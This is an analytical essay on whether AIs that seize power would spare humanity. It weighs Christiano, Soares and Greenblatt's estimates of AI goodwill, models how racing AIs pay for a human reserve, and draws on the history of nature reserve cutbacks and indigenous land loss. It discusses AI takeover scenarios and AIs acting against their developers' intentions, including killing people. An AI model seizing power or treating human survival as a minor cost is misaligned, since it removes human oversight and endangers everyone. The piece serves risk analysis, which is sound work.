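Humans are only one example of a kind mind. Yudkowsky attributes our kindness to particular circumstances, such as ancestors who needed to trade favours and who used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that AIs have their own particular circumstances, since companies train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well. He also argues that training would do little to remove a preference that uses only a trillionth of an AI's resources. His one exception is that kindness would eventually disappear if developers kept training an already very capable AI on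 tasks where being kind was a serious handicap.

Soares accepts that an AI might care slightly about something like humans, but doubts this would do us much good. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could instead turn them into beings who understood friendship. An AI with a small budget for humans might find something it preferred to actual humans, such as an improved imitation of them. Or it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Even a well-meaning AI would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

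Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is, because most people who tried to help a creature and saw that it hated the result would try something else. An AI can notice that humans object to being killed without having a complete theory of what they want. The exchange made Soares a little more inclined to think that an AI might keep the people who already exist and warp them to its own taste.

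His objection is therefore stronger against a comfortable reserve than against survival. Neither of them dwells on a weakness in the analogy with human kindness, which is that generous total spending on other creatures doesn't ensure that any particular creature gets enough. Humans were presumably spending more than a millionth of their resources on other creatures in 1995, when only 51 kākāpō were left. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers some reassurance by arguing that people mostly endanger species that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that they mistreat farm animals because they profit from them. Superintelligences would need few resources to keep humans and would have no use for them, so even slight goodwill could be enough.

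The small share of resources a reserve needs also matters only to an agent that divides its resources by share. Suppose an AI values the Earth as much as one galaxy and would have to give up four galaxies to save it. If it adds up the value of everything it owns, it will refuse, however many billions of other galaxies it has. If it instead sets aside a fixed fraction of its resources for humans, a billionth is enough. One critic of Greenblatt's notes objected that he had assumed the second kind of AI without saying so, and that someone who prefers peaches to apples doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices in actual decisions, which people show all the time. He said that even people who care mostly about the total amount of good in the universe probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That seems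 right about people, but whether training would produce AIs with the same reluctance is still a guess.

### A chain of estimates

Greenblatt tries to estimate, in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", how many people would die if AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized nearly all power. He counts uploading people against their will as death, and would also count changing someone's mind beyond recognition without their consent.

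He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that they have such a motive and it is enough. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and for the possibility that they don't want rapid growth. This leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

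In addition to the risk from industry, Greenblatt gives a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something to them as bad as death. If industry has not already caused extinction, he gives a further 5% chance that the takeover itself does, since killing people may help the AIs win or hold power. The three risks total about 25%. If humanity survives, he still expects about 35% of people to die, so on average about half of those now alive would die.

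The result depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter who shares much of Greenblatt's reasoning puts the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%. That change alone lowers the 70% to about 10% and makes mass death from industrial expansion the likely outcome. There is little evidence to show which estimate is more accurate.

They also disagree about where the motive would come from. Greenblatt thinks, very tentatively, that about 60% of the case rests on trade and 40% on the AIs' own preferences. Aliens whom the AIs met later might reward them for keeping humans alive. Distant civilisations that the AIs never meet might do the same through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. The commenter gives only about 1% to preferences from training and 5–10% to aliens. If the motive is mainly trade, the kind of reserve humans get depends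 on what the trading partners want. A partner content with stored brain scans would give an AI no reason to preserve the oceans.

### Impatience and mistakes

Greenblatt describes three situations in which slight caring would fail, one of which is that the AI is impatient. An AI loses less than a billionth of what it values by waiting a month only if it cares about resources in the distant future almost as much as resources today. If it discounted the future at 3% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor, it would lose 0.25% by waiting a month, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that an AI this impatient would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

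The AI might also never get round to providing the reserve. Human organisations almost never do tiny, cheap tasks well when they are unrelated to their main work, because somebody still has to notice and organise each one. Greenblatt thinks that AIs carrying out a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, and that such neglect is unlikely. The third situation, a race between AIs that cannot coordinate, has a much larger effect on the reserve's cost.

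### What a race does to the price

For a sole ruler, a month's delay means losing a few galaxies out of billions. A racer loses ground to its rivals. Suppose ten AIs start with equal economies that all grow at the same rate, and whatever is within reach is finally divided in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses to protect humans while the other nine carry on, its share falls from 10% to the following:

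| Time each economy takes to double | Share after a one-month pause | Share after a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 months | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 month | 5.3% | 0.003% |

If economies double every three months, a kind AI that pauses for one month while racing nine others loses 19% of what it would otherwise have had. A sole ruler would lose a billionth from the same pause, so the racer loses a fraction 190 million times as large. The ten AIs together still lose only a billionth. Most of what the kind AI gives up goes to the other nine, whose motives may be worse.

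Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Going a few days faster gains society as a whole almost nothing, but it can greatly increase one competitor's share. Soares doubts that resource fights would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. He thinks such races would be rare, but that the winner probably wouldn't care about us anyway.

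The cost of a pause depends on how fast an automated economy can grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Once robots replace workers, factories can make everything they need, including more robots, and he calculates that output could double roughly every year without any new technology. Shulman expects better technology to shorten the doubling time to a few months, or even one month. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

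Nothing like this has happened yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, though humanoid robot production doubles every six months, with only about 16,000 made in 2025. At the average rate, a month's pause would hardly matter. But robots still need people to build and run them, and Binder's calculation starts from the point when they no longer do.

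A racer that supports humans indefinitely has an ongoing expense as well as a pause, and the growth it loses to that expense compounds. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output, and leaving the other half for people, would double every 20 months. After ten years it would be about a sixteenth the size of a rival that doubled every 12 months. For this reason, he expects whoever controls the machines to reinvest most of their output. Keeping people in shelters would take far less than half of any large economy, so the competitive disadvantage of maintaining a minimal reserve would soon become negligible. But a reserve that guaranteed humans a constant share of output would remain expensive however rich its guarantor became.

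The Earth is at greatest risk early in the race. Industry that gave off more heat than the planet can radiate into space would make the Earth uninhabitable. Shulman puts the limit at roughly a million watts per person, about a thousand times what civilisation uses now. Energy use would reach that limit after ten doublings, or two and a half years at one doubling every three months. A racer that stopped there before building enough industry in space would fall behind any rival that kept growing.

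All ten could stop together. Each would then keep its 10% share and lose only its portion of the billionth, so even very slight goodwill would be enough to sustain the reserve. But each would need to be sure that the others had stopped, which is why the governments in Plan A inspect one another's industry. Without such an agreement, a racer that cared about humans could still store brain scans or run a few sealed shelters by itself, but it could not save the oceans, because any rival could boil them.

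## How often are nature reserves cut back, and why?

Estimates of what an AI would spare are guesses about minds nobody has built, but governments have a long record of dealing with creatures that cannot defend themselves. They set land aside for wildlife, usually intending to protect it permanently, and some later found that it would be worth more as a mine or a reservoir. How often governments changed the rules gives a rough idea of how long a reserve lasts when whoever guarantees it can change their mind.

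Conservation researchers call reserve cutbacks made by law PADDD, short for protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement. PADDD is one part of erosion, which here means any loss of protection over time, whether by law, neglect or force.

### Three ways to cut back a reserve

Downgrading loosens the rules inside a reserve without changing its boundary. For example, a presidential decree in 2010 approved oil exploration in 3,897 km² of Virunga National Park, a home of mountain gorillas in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019, *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat*).

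Downsizing shrinks a reserve by moving its boundary. In 2007 Oman reduced its Arabian Oryx Sanctuary from 34,000 km² to 2,824 km², and oil and gas companies began work on the land removed from the sanctuary.

Degazettement ends the legal protection of a whole area. PADDDtracker, the public database of these events, gives the example of a government that removes an entire category of reserve from its protected system but still owns the land.

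The database counts an event once the authorities sign it into law, even if nobody drills or digs. It leaves out illegal logging, weak enforcement, and closures caused by war or lack of money. An event is therefore a change in what the guarantor promises, which may come long before or after any damage.

### What the archives contain

*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, by Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (*Science*, 2019), is the main global count of cutbacks to nature reserves. The researchers searched archives and consulted experts for the United States and the nine Amazonian countries. They added records from 66 other countries, some from equally systematic searches and others from chance finds and volunteers.

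| | World, 1892–2018 | United States, 1892–2017 | Amazonian countries, 1961–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3,749 in 73 countries | 269 | 440 |
| Land removed from protection | 519,857 km² | 15,555 km² | 154,857 km² |
| Land under looser rules | 1,659,972 km² | 511,307 km² | 209,004 km² |
| Share of events with an industrial cause | 62% of those with a known cause | 13% | 83% |

Governments loosened rules far more often than they abolished reserves. Of the 3,749 events, 2,705 were downgrades (looser rules), 698 were downsizings (smaller reserves) and 346 were degazettements (abolished reserves). Together they affected an area about the size of Mexico, and roughly a quarter of it lost protection altogether.

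"Industrial" here covers large-scale extraction and development. Roads, dams, power lines and other infrastructure account for 1,339 events, far more than mining (170), industrial farming (140) or oil and gas (87). Another 28% of the events with a known cause came from local pressure on land, such as from villages and small farms, or from the claims of people whom a reserve had displaced. The cause in each record is the activity that the new law allowed, so the records show that somebody stood to gain in most cases, though not who lobbied for the change.

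Governments later fully or partly reversed 24% of these cutbacks, and in 5% of cases they protected other land at the same time to make up for the loss.

In the Amazonian countries, the events affected 245 areas, or 12% of those that governments had designated, and 32 of the events were outright abolitions. Colombia cut back 85% of its areas at some point and Peru 43%, because both reformed national laws in ways that opened many areas at once to mining, farming or infrastructure. Brazil cut back 4%, and Guyana and Suriname cut back none. Across the region, governments later reversed 67% of the events.

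Bolivia's figure is only 5%, partly because Bolivian law allows oil and gas extraction in some parks from the day they are founded. A new drilling permit in one of those parks doesn't weaken its existing legal protection, so it isn't counted as a cutback. A Bolivian park with many wells can therefore have fewer recorded cutbacks than a Colombian park where nobody has ever drilled.

### What the counts hide

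One regulation accounts for 186 of the 269 events in the American total. In 2016 the National Park Service provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in parks for traditional purposes, as long as this had no significant ecological impact. Of the other 83 events, 34 had industrial causes. Permission for a tribe to gather plants in one park counts as one event, the same as the 1905 law that took almost a third of Yosemite for logging and mining.

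Worldwide, 89% of events came from legal acts that affected several areas at once. In 2015, for example, the Congolese parliament passed a Hydrocarbon Code that let the authorities permit oil exploration in any protected area in the country. The database counts such an act once for each area it affects, so governments made far fewer than 3,749 decisions, but a single decision could threaten many areas.

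The printed text also swaps two counts. It gives the number of events from 2008 to 2018 as 2,898 (64% of the 3,710 with known dates) and the number since 2000 as 2,398 (78%). But 2,898 is 78% of 3,710, so the larger number belongs to the longer period. Even with the counts corrected, most known events are recent. Governments have not necessarily become less likely to keep their commitments, because there are many more reserves to cut back than there were in 1950, and recent laws are easier to find.

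The totals also grow as people search harder. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) and its conservation implications*, an early survey of published literature and news reports, found 89 events in 27 countries. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of Myanmar, reports that the database held 4,962 events in 78 countries by 2021. This total may include proposals that never became law. Golden Kroner and colleagues had already listed at least 847 proposals besides their 3,749 enacted events, so the real increase since their count could be small.

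The database had only one event for Myanmar, but the new study's search of the national archives, the official gazette and forest department reports found 73 between 1989 and 2020. They affected 20 of the country's 46 protected areas, and one wildlife sanctuary lost 83% of its land.

The number of events is also a poor guide to the area affected. In *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) in marine protected areas*, Albrecht, Cook and colleagues (2021) found only 43 events at sea, most of them in Australian waters, but these affected at least 1.2 million km².

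New reserves elsewhere make up for some of the losses. National University of Singapore's *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity* (2024) summarises a study of 16 countries and regions that cut back protection on land between 2011 and 2020. Only 19% set aside land to replace what they had cut. If new reserves created for other reasons also count, 63% replaced the lost area, but only 33% restored the lost protection for threatened mammals, and 20% for amphibians. The new land was often not where the animals lived. A species that survives only in one valley gains nothing from a larger reserve in another, and neither would a people whose reserve had protected their home.

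### A rough hazard rate

The hazard rate of a protection is the chance per year that someone cuts it back or ends it, given that it is still in force. The Amazonian data allow a crude estimate of this rate because they cover both the reserves that governments cut back and those they left alone.

Suppose that the areas had stood for 25 years on average. Then 88% of them came through 25 years untouched. If the yearly hazard *h* was constant,

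(1 − *h*)²⁵ = 0.88, so *h* ≈ 0.5%

If a reserve has a 12% chance of being cut back in each 25-year period, its chance of lasting a century untouched is 0.88⁴, or about 60%. On this estimate, governments would cut back about 40% of reserves at least once within a century and leave only about 0.6% untouched over a thousand years.

The 25 years are an assumption, and the answer depends on it:

| Average age of the areas | Hazard per year | Cut back within a century |
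|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.9% | 57% |
| 25 years | 0.5% | 40% |
| 35 years | 0.4% | 31% |

Complete abolition is much rarer. If the 32 abolitions each involved a different area, they affected about 1.6% of the total, which means an area has about a 0.06% chance of being abolished each year and a 6% chance within a century. The 40% also includes reserves whose protection was later restored.

The Amazonian rate may be low by world standards. Golden Kroner and colleagues report that systematic searches found cutbacks in 20% of Australia's protected areas on land and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Myanmar's rate, 20 out of 46, is also 43%.

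One good reason to doubt that the rate is constant is that some reserves are much more exposed than others. If governments never touched four-fifths of reserves, and the remaining fifth faced a risk of 3.6% a year, governments would have cut back 12% of the total after 25 years, as in the Amazonian data. But after a century they would have cut back only about 19%, because few exposed reserves would be left. The same data therefore fit a future with half as many losses as a constant rate would imply.

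The rate of cutbacks also changes with circumstances. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that it had risen in the Amazonian countries since the 1960s. In Brazil, almost half of all enacted and proposed cutbacks date from 2010 to 2017, and these were mainly to allow hydroelectric dams. A reserve can be safe for decades because nobody has a use for its river, then come under threat within a few years when someone wants to dam it.

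Finally, the calculation assumes that each reserve's risk is independent, but most events come from acts that affect many reserves at once, a pattern called correlated failure. A country with a hundred reserves might lose none for fifty years and then open all of them to drilling with one vote. The average yearly loss could still be 0.5%, but having many reserves would offer little safety. Correlated failure also makes the estimate less reliable, because the 245 affected areas reflect far fewer independent decisions.

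### Land that nobody wanted

All these rates probably make legal protection look more effective than it is. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found that protected areas tend to be on land with little value for other uses, such as high, steep ground far from roads and cities. If nobody wants to use the land, a national park's survival for a century is weak evidence that its legal status kept anyone out.

In the example above, the average chance that a reserve loses some protection within a century is about 19%, but for reserves in the exposed fifth it is 97%. Someone designing a reserve for a valuable place needs the higher figure rather than the average.

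Research finds that reserves are cut back more often where land is worth more. Golden Kroner and colleagues cite work showing that in the tropics, governments are more likely to cut back large reserves near centres of population. *Protected Areas Under Threat* reviews earlier studies and finds that economic motives are the most common driver. It describes each cut as a bargain between two hypothetical groups, one that wants development and one that wants conservation. When the expected profit from logging or mining rises, the first group pushes harder, and the result depends on which group has more power and how much the law constrains the decision.

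A human reserve on Earth would probably start in the exposed group and become more like the mountainside once industry had moved into space.

### Loss without a change in the law

A reserve can also fail while the laws protecting it remain in force. Jones and colleagues (2018) found that about a third of the world's protected land was under intense human pressure, such as from roads, farms and towns. A newer global comparison, *Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals*, also finds considerable pressure inside protected areas, though far less than outside them.

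Fire can destroy protected forest without changing its legal status, so these losses don't count as protected area downgrading, downsizing or degazettement (PADDD). Bousfield and Morton (2026), in *Escalating Fire‐Driven Forest Loss in Protected Tropical Forests*, estimate that severe fires have destroyed more than 40,000 km² of protected tropical forest since 2001, a third of it in 2024. That year's loss was nearly as large as the area the United States removed from protection between 1892 and 2017.

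Neglect is harder to see. *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation*, from the University of Kent, describes projects that lose their money or staff without any formal notice, while governments still count them as successes. About 28% of the United Kingdom's land is protected on paper, but wildlife organisations judge that less than 6% is managed effectively for nature. The researchers say that most funding is short-term and pays for setting up projects rather than maintaining them. The preserves in *AI 2040* could be neglected in the same way.

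To find out how much protection achieves, researchers have to correct for the siting problem. They match each protected patch with an unprotected one of similar elevation, slope and distance from a city, then compare the two. The results are mixed.

*Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* used this method for 483 species of land mammal. It found that species disappeared from places protected continuously since the 1970s at half the rate of matched places that were never protected. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* found that strict protection reduced forest loss by 25%, though the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero. An older study, *Protected Areas in South Asia Have Not Prevented Habitat Loss*, found no significant effect on habitat. So legal protection usually seems to slow the damage,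 but in some regions it may not.

Neglect can also lead to legal cutbacks. The South Asian study recommended abolishing or redrawing the most badly damaged reserves so that official totals would be more accurate. In Brazil, governments were more likely to shrink or abolish reserves that had already lost a lot of forest, according to Golden Kroner and colleagues.

Conservationists reintroduced the Arabian oryx to the area of Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary in 1982, ten years after it had died out in the wild. The herd grew until poachers devastated it in the mid-1990s. Oman's government then cited the poaching as a reason to remove more than nine-tenths of the sanctuary, and the land it removed coincided with oil and gas concessions. A guarantor that fails to keep poachers out can thus use the damage as an excuse to take the land. Qin and colleagues report that oryx and gazelle numbers have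 continued to fall in what remains of the sanctuary.

### Two monuments in Utah

Since 2017, the United States has repeatedly changed its protection of two desert areas in southern Utah. President Clinton made Grand Staircase–Escalante a national monument in 1996. President Obama did the same for Bears Ears in 2016, at the request of Native American tribes to whom the land is sacred. Monument status bans new mining and drilling. Grand Staircase–Escalante has large coal reserves, and the land around Bears Ears contains uranium.

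The acreages come from KSL's *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*:

| | Before December 2017 | After Trump's first cut | After Biden's order of 2021 | After Trump's cut of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears Ears | 1.35 million acres | 228,000 | Restored | 121,000 |
| Grand Staircase–Escalante | 1.87 million acres | 1 million | Restored | 182,000 |

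Most of the land in Bears Ears has had monument status for a little under six of the ten years since 2016.

Supporters say the cuts do not leave the land unprotected. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called the latest cut "right-sizing", according to KUER's *Trump slashes Utah’s Bears Ears and Grand Staircase-Escalante by 90%* (2026). He said that other protections remain in force, and that a monument should cover the smallest area that will protect its antiquities. But the order for Bears Ears specifically mentions copper and uranium. It also undoes years of joint work with five tribes, who helped write the management plan that took effect in early 2025.

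Conservation groups and the state of Utah are both asking the courts to limit what a president can do. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets presidents "declare" monuments and "reserve" land for them. In their amended complaint, NRDC (2026) and other conservation groups argue that the Act does not let presidents abolish a monument in whole or in part, and that only Congress can. Utah and two of its counties are challenging Biden's restoration of the Utah monuments, and a federal appeals court revived their case in June 2026 (Winslow, 2026, *Court revives lawsuit challenging decision to expand Utah national monuments*).

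The conservation groups first sued in 2017, but the courts put their case on hold when Biden restored the monuments, so it never settled whether the first cut was legal. That question has arisen again, and in October 2026 a judge reopened the case and ordered the government to give 48 hours' notice before anyone disturbs the ground on the land it has removed from the monuments. Tribes were also in court over the cuts in November, according to *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments* (Abourezk, 2026).

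Restoring a reserve's boundary does not undo everything that happened while it was gone. Knappenberger's *Groups reopen suit to block Utah national monument reduction* reports the groups' complaint that mining companies staked claims on the land after the 2017 cut and again in 2026. The groups say Biden acted too late to prevent new claims and damage to the ground. Nobody can put back a bulldozed burial site, so for places like that, the total time under protection matters less than whether any gap was long enough for someone to start digging.

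Restoring protection late can still help where the damage is slower. Yosemite lost about a third of its land in 1905 and 1906, and Congress protected more than half of that land again, as wilderness, in 1964. Qin and colleagues report that roads now break up the forests there less than the forests that never regained protection.

### The Arctic refuge

The coastal plain of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, in north-eastern Alaska, stayed protected for much longer. It may hold between 4 and 12 billion barrels of recoverable oil. Golden Kroner and colleagues count 114 failed proposals over 30 years to allow drilling there before Congress approved it in 2017.

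Opponents of a reserve can keep trying to cut it back, so its defenders have to win every time. If a reserve had a 99% chance of surviving each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 32% chance of surviving 114 of them. Real attempts are not independent, since a Congress that has just rejected a bill will probably reject the next one. But a change in control of Congress can remove most of the protection at once.

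A 2017 law required the government to auction drilling leases in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. The first sale, in January 2021, brought in $14 million and attracted no major oil companies, according to *Oil majors opt out of federal ANWR lease sale* (Oil & Gas Journal). The Biden administration then restricted drilling in the refuge. It held a second sale in January 2025 because Congress had required one, but nobody bid. After Trump returned to office, Congress passed a law requiring at least four more sales by 2035, according to *Little interest in first Trump lease sale in Alaska wildlife refuge* (Patteson 2026).

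In the first of these, on 5 June 2026, two bidders paid $3.7 million, or roughly $51 an acre, for about a tenth of the land on offer. One of them was a corporation owned by the state of Alaska. Three months earlier, a sale in another part of Arctic Alaska, close to existing oil fields, had raised $164.7 million from 11 companies.

By November 2026 there was still no drilling. Alaska Public Media's *Oil hunt in Arctic refuge is on hold until at least mid-January* (2026) reports that the state corporation was waiting for federal permission to survey the plain for oil. A judge was also considering a challenge to the whole leasing programme from Democratic states, tribes and environmental groups. Nine years after the refuge lost its legal protection against drilling, lawsuits and a lack of buyers were still preventing it. Neither obstacle is guaranteed to last, and a higher oil price could bring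 the buyers back.

The people most affected disagree about what the reserve should protect. The Gwich'in depend on the caribou that give birth on the coastal plain. They consider the plain sacred and want it permanently closed to drilling. But Kaktovik, the only community inside the refuge, supports the oil and gas lease sales. Los Angeles Times' *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* (2026) quotes an Iñupiat group that describes the sales as the result of a decades-long campaign by local leaders for self-determination on their own land. They saw the boundary that protected the caribou as a rule outsiders had imposed on their home.

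## What happened to land reserved for indigenous peoples?

Unlike caribou, people who live on a reserve can sign treaties, go to court and refuse to sell. Governments have made and broken promises about indigenous land for centuries, so we have plenty of evidence on how much these advantages help. However, indigenous peoples were able to compete, so the comparison with beings who cannot fails from the start.

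Settlers and their governments took most of North America by force and through laws that indigenous people had no vote on, while European diseases killed a large part of the indigenous population. Where the two sides were more evenly matched, indigenous nations often resisted successfully. In 1866–67 the Sioux chief Red Cloud fought the United States to keep settlers off treaty land, and the government made peace largely on his terms.

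Many reservations were also remnants of a people's own land, not shelters given by a stronger party. A tribe typically ceded most of its territory by treaty and kept, or "reserved", the rest. The later losses are therefore better evidence of how a guarantor behaves once the land it promised to protect becomes valuable, and they can't be used to measure a competitive disadvantage.

### Gold in the Black Hills

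The Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 ended Red Cloud's war and set apart the Great Sioux Reservation for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The reservation covered about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The United States agreed to keep unauthorised outsiders away and to feed the inhabitants for four years while they took up farming. It could acquire any of the land later only if three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed.

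The Supreme Court recounted what happened next in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980). In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an expedition through the Black Hills, and newspapers reported gold there. At first the army turned prospectors back, sometimes by force. But General Sheridan, who gave those orders, said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million.

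After the talks failed, President Grant decided that the army would stop resisting the miners. Sheridan reported the decision in a letter of November 1875, with instructions to carry it out "quietly" and keep it confidential. No law had changed, so a database like PADDDtracker, which records only legal changes, would have shown the reservation as intact for more than a year afterward, while miners arrived in large numbers.

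The treaty allowed the Sioux to hunt outside the reservation, but that December officials told those doing so to return by 31 January or be treated as hostile. The winter made this impossible. The army attacked, lost to the Sioux at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, and then won the war. It took weapons and horses from those who surrendered, which left them unable to hunt and dependent on government rations.

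Congress used that dependence in August 1876, when it voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners arrived with an agreement already written and collected signatures from only 10% of the adult men. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877 and took more than seven million acres. In return, it promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves, on condition that children went to school and people living on good farmland worked it.

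The treaty had given the reservation a clear boundary, a guarantor and a strict rule for any sale. These protections did little to help the people living there, because they depended for food on the party that wanted the land.

### A century of litigation

For over forty years the Sioux could not bring a claim, because nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress consented in 1920 and the Sioux sued, but the Court of Claims dismissed the case in 1942. The Sioux tried again before a new commission in 1950. They lost in 1954 but persuaded the commission in 1958 to reconsider, because their former lawyer had presented an inadequate record. The commission ruled in their favor in 1974.

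The following year the Court of Claims ruled that its 1942 dismissal barred the claim to interest, although the judges doubted that there was "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" in American history. Congress waived the bar in 1978. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980, 103 years after the seizure.

The award was $17.1 million, which the commission had judged to be the value of the hills in 1877, plus 5% simple interest a year, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

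The Sioux refused the money. Mario Gonzalez, the lawyer who stopped the payment to the Oglala Sioux, explained in a local school's oral history series that accepting it could forfeit all claims to the hills, according to South Dakota's public broadcaster (SDPB, 2022). The award has been earning interest in a federal account since. SDPB put it at $2 billion, while the Oglala Lakota columnist Giago (2022), in *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land*, put it at about $863 million.

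The tribes have never published the balance. Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale* reports that the Oglala Sioux objected when a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for it. The tribe argued that disclosure would lead other parties to bargain harder with the tribes and individuals to press for an immediate payout. Its president, Frank Star Comes Out, said the tribe would never sell the hills, though he was open to talks about other ways to settle the claim.

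Giago described the people refusing this money as the poorest in America. Their refusal shows that a right to compensation does little to protect a reserve whose inhabitants wouldn't have sold at any price. A court can order the guarantor to pay for what it took, but money can't replace hills that are sacred to the Sioux.

### How allotment broke up the reservations

Congress openly overrode a treaty to take the Black Hills. Ten years later, it began taking far more tribal land without formally ending any treaties. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, the government divided tribal land into individual parcels of 40 to 160 acres, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. That is an average loss of about 2.2% of the remaining land each year, a rate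 that would halve tribal land every 31 years.

Most of the loss came from the rules on "surplus" land. Suppose 2,000 people shared a million-acre reservation. Even if each received the full 160 acres, allotment would use only 320,000 acres, and the government could then declare the other 680,000 surplus and open them to settlers. Smaller tribes had more surplus land to sell, so a people who had lost many members to war and disease lost more land as a result.

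Owners could lose their parcels too. The government was supposed to hold each one in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not freely sell it and the state could not tax it. Owners then received ordinary title, and many sold because they needed cash or lost their farms because they could not pay the taxes. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for anyone they considered competent, and some owners received taxable title without asking for it.

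Some supporters of allotment sincerely believed that it would protect Native Americans. They thought Congress, which could take a tribe's land with a single act, would hesitate to seize thousands of private farms. They were partly right, since Congress rarely seized the farms. But owners could sell their land or lose it for debt, so title protected them only while they stayed solvent, and each sale made it harder for the remaining owners to live as a community. The surplus rules also gave settlers who cared nothing for the welfare of Native Americans a reason to support the policy.

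### What Congress could do alone

An 1867 treaty gave the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache the same safeguard the Sioux had, which was that no reservation land could be ceded unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1900 Congress opened their reservation to settlement under an agreement that too few men had signed. The agreement allotted land to individuals, left 480,000 acres for common grazing, and paid $2 million for the rest. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop the opening.

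The Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), holding that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with treaties made with Native Americans. It treated the matter as a political question that judges should not review, so tribes who felt wronged had to seek redress from Congress, which had broken the treaty. The Court also presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, and described the land transaction as "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property.

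In the Sioux case, the justices abandoned part of this reasoning. They refused to presume good faith and told courts to examine the historical record before deciding whether the government owed compensation. But they left intact Congress's power to break treaties. Since 1980, a tribe in the Sioux's position has therefore had a better chance of being paid for land it loses, but not of keeping that land.

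### How much land was left, and how good was it?

The acreage lost to allotment does not include land that tribes lost before 1887. Farrell, Burow and colleagues tried to calculate the total loss in the contiguous United States in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021). They used treaties, court records, government archives and tribes' own publications to list the counties where each tribe had once lived. They then compared those counties with the tribe's present land, which the Census Bureau maps in much finer detail.

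Tribes had a documented presence across 7.0 million km² in the earlier period and have a recognised presence in about 427,000 km² today, a fall of 94%. The fall is 99% if land that several tribes shared is counted once for each of them. About 42% of the tribes in the historical records now have no recognised land. Those that still have land hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, and half hold 0.4% or less.

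Counting a whole county when a tribe used only part of it overstates how much land the tribe once had, while gaps in the early records lead to underestimates. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but every tribe in the data that still has land has less than before.

The typical distance between a tribe's old and new land was 131 km, and the longest was 2,774 km. To judge whether the new land was worse, Farrell and colleagues mostly compared features that settlement could not have changed much:

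| Feature | Present land compared with former land |
|---|---|
| Days above 100°F (38°C) | Nearly two more a year |
| Annual precipitation | 23% lower |
| Chance of lying over an oil or gas basin | 19% lower |
| Elevation | 21% lower |
| Ruggedness | 29% lower |
| Carbon in the soil | About the same |

Flatter, lower land is generally easier to farm, but heat and lack of rain make farming harder, so the researchers call the results for agriculture mixed. Nearly half of the tribes also ended up with a higher wildfire risk.

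Nature reserves often survived on land that nobody wanted, and governments tended to move indigenous peoples to such land. But governments could not always judge its future value. In the 1870s the Osage bought a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, partly because the land looked too poor to attract settlers, and it turned out to contain a great deal of oil. The tribe kept the mineral rights in common, and by the 1920s its members were rich. Courts then appointed guardians, usually white, to manage the money of many Osage. Some guardians stole from them, and criminals murdered dozens of Osage for their shares of the oil money.

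### A reservation that still existed

When Congress divided tribal land in Oklahoma into parcels through allotment, it did not clearly abolish the reservations, which unintentionally helped the tribes later. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), a man whom the state had convicted of crimes on former Muscogee (Creek) land argued that Oklahoma had no power to try him, because he was Native American and the land was still a reservation.

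The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that only Congress can end a reservation, that it must do so clearly, and that the state had not ended this one by acting for a century as if it were gone. The ruling covered about three million acres, including most of Tulsa. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to several other tribes, whose reservations together make up roughly 40% of the state.

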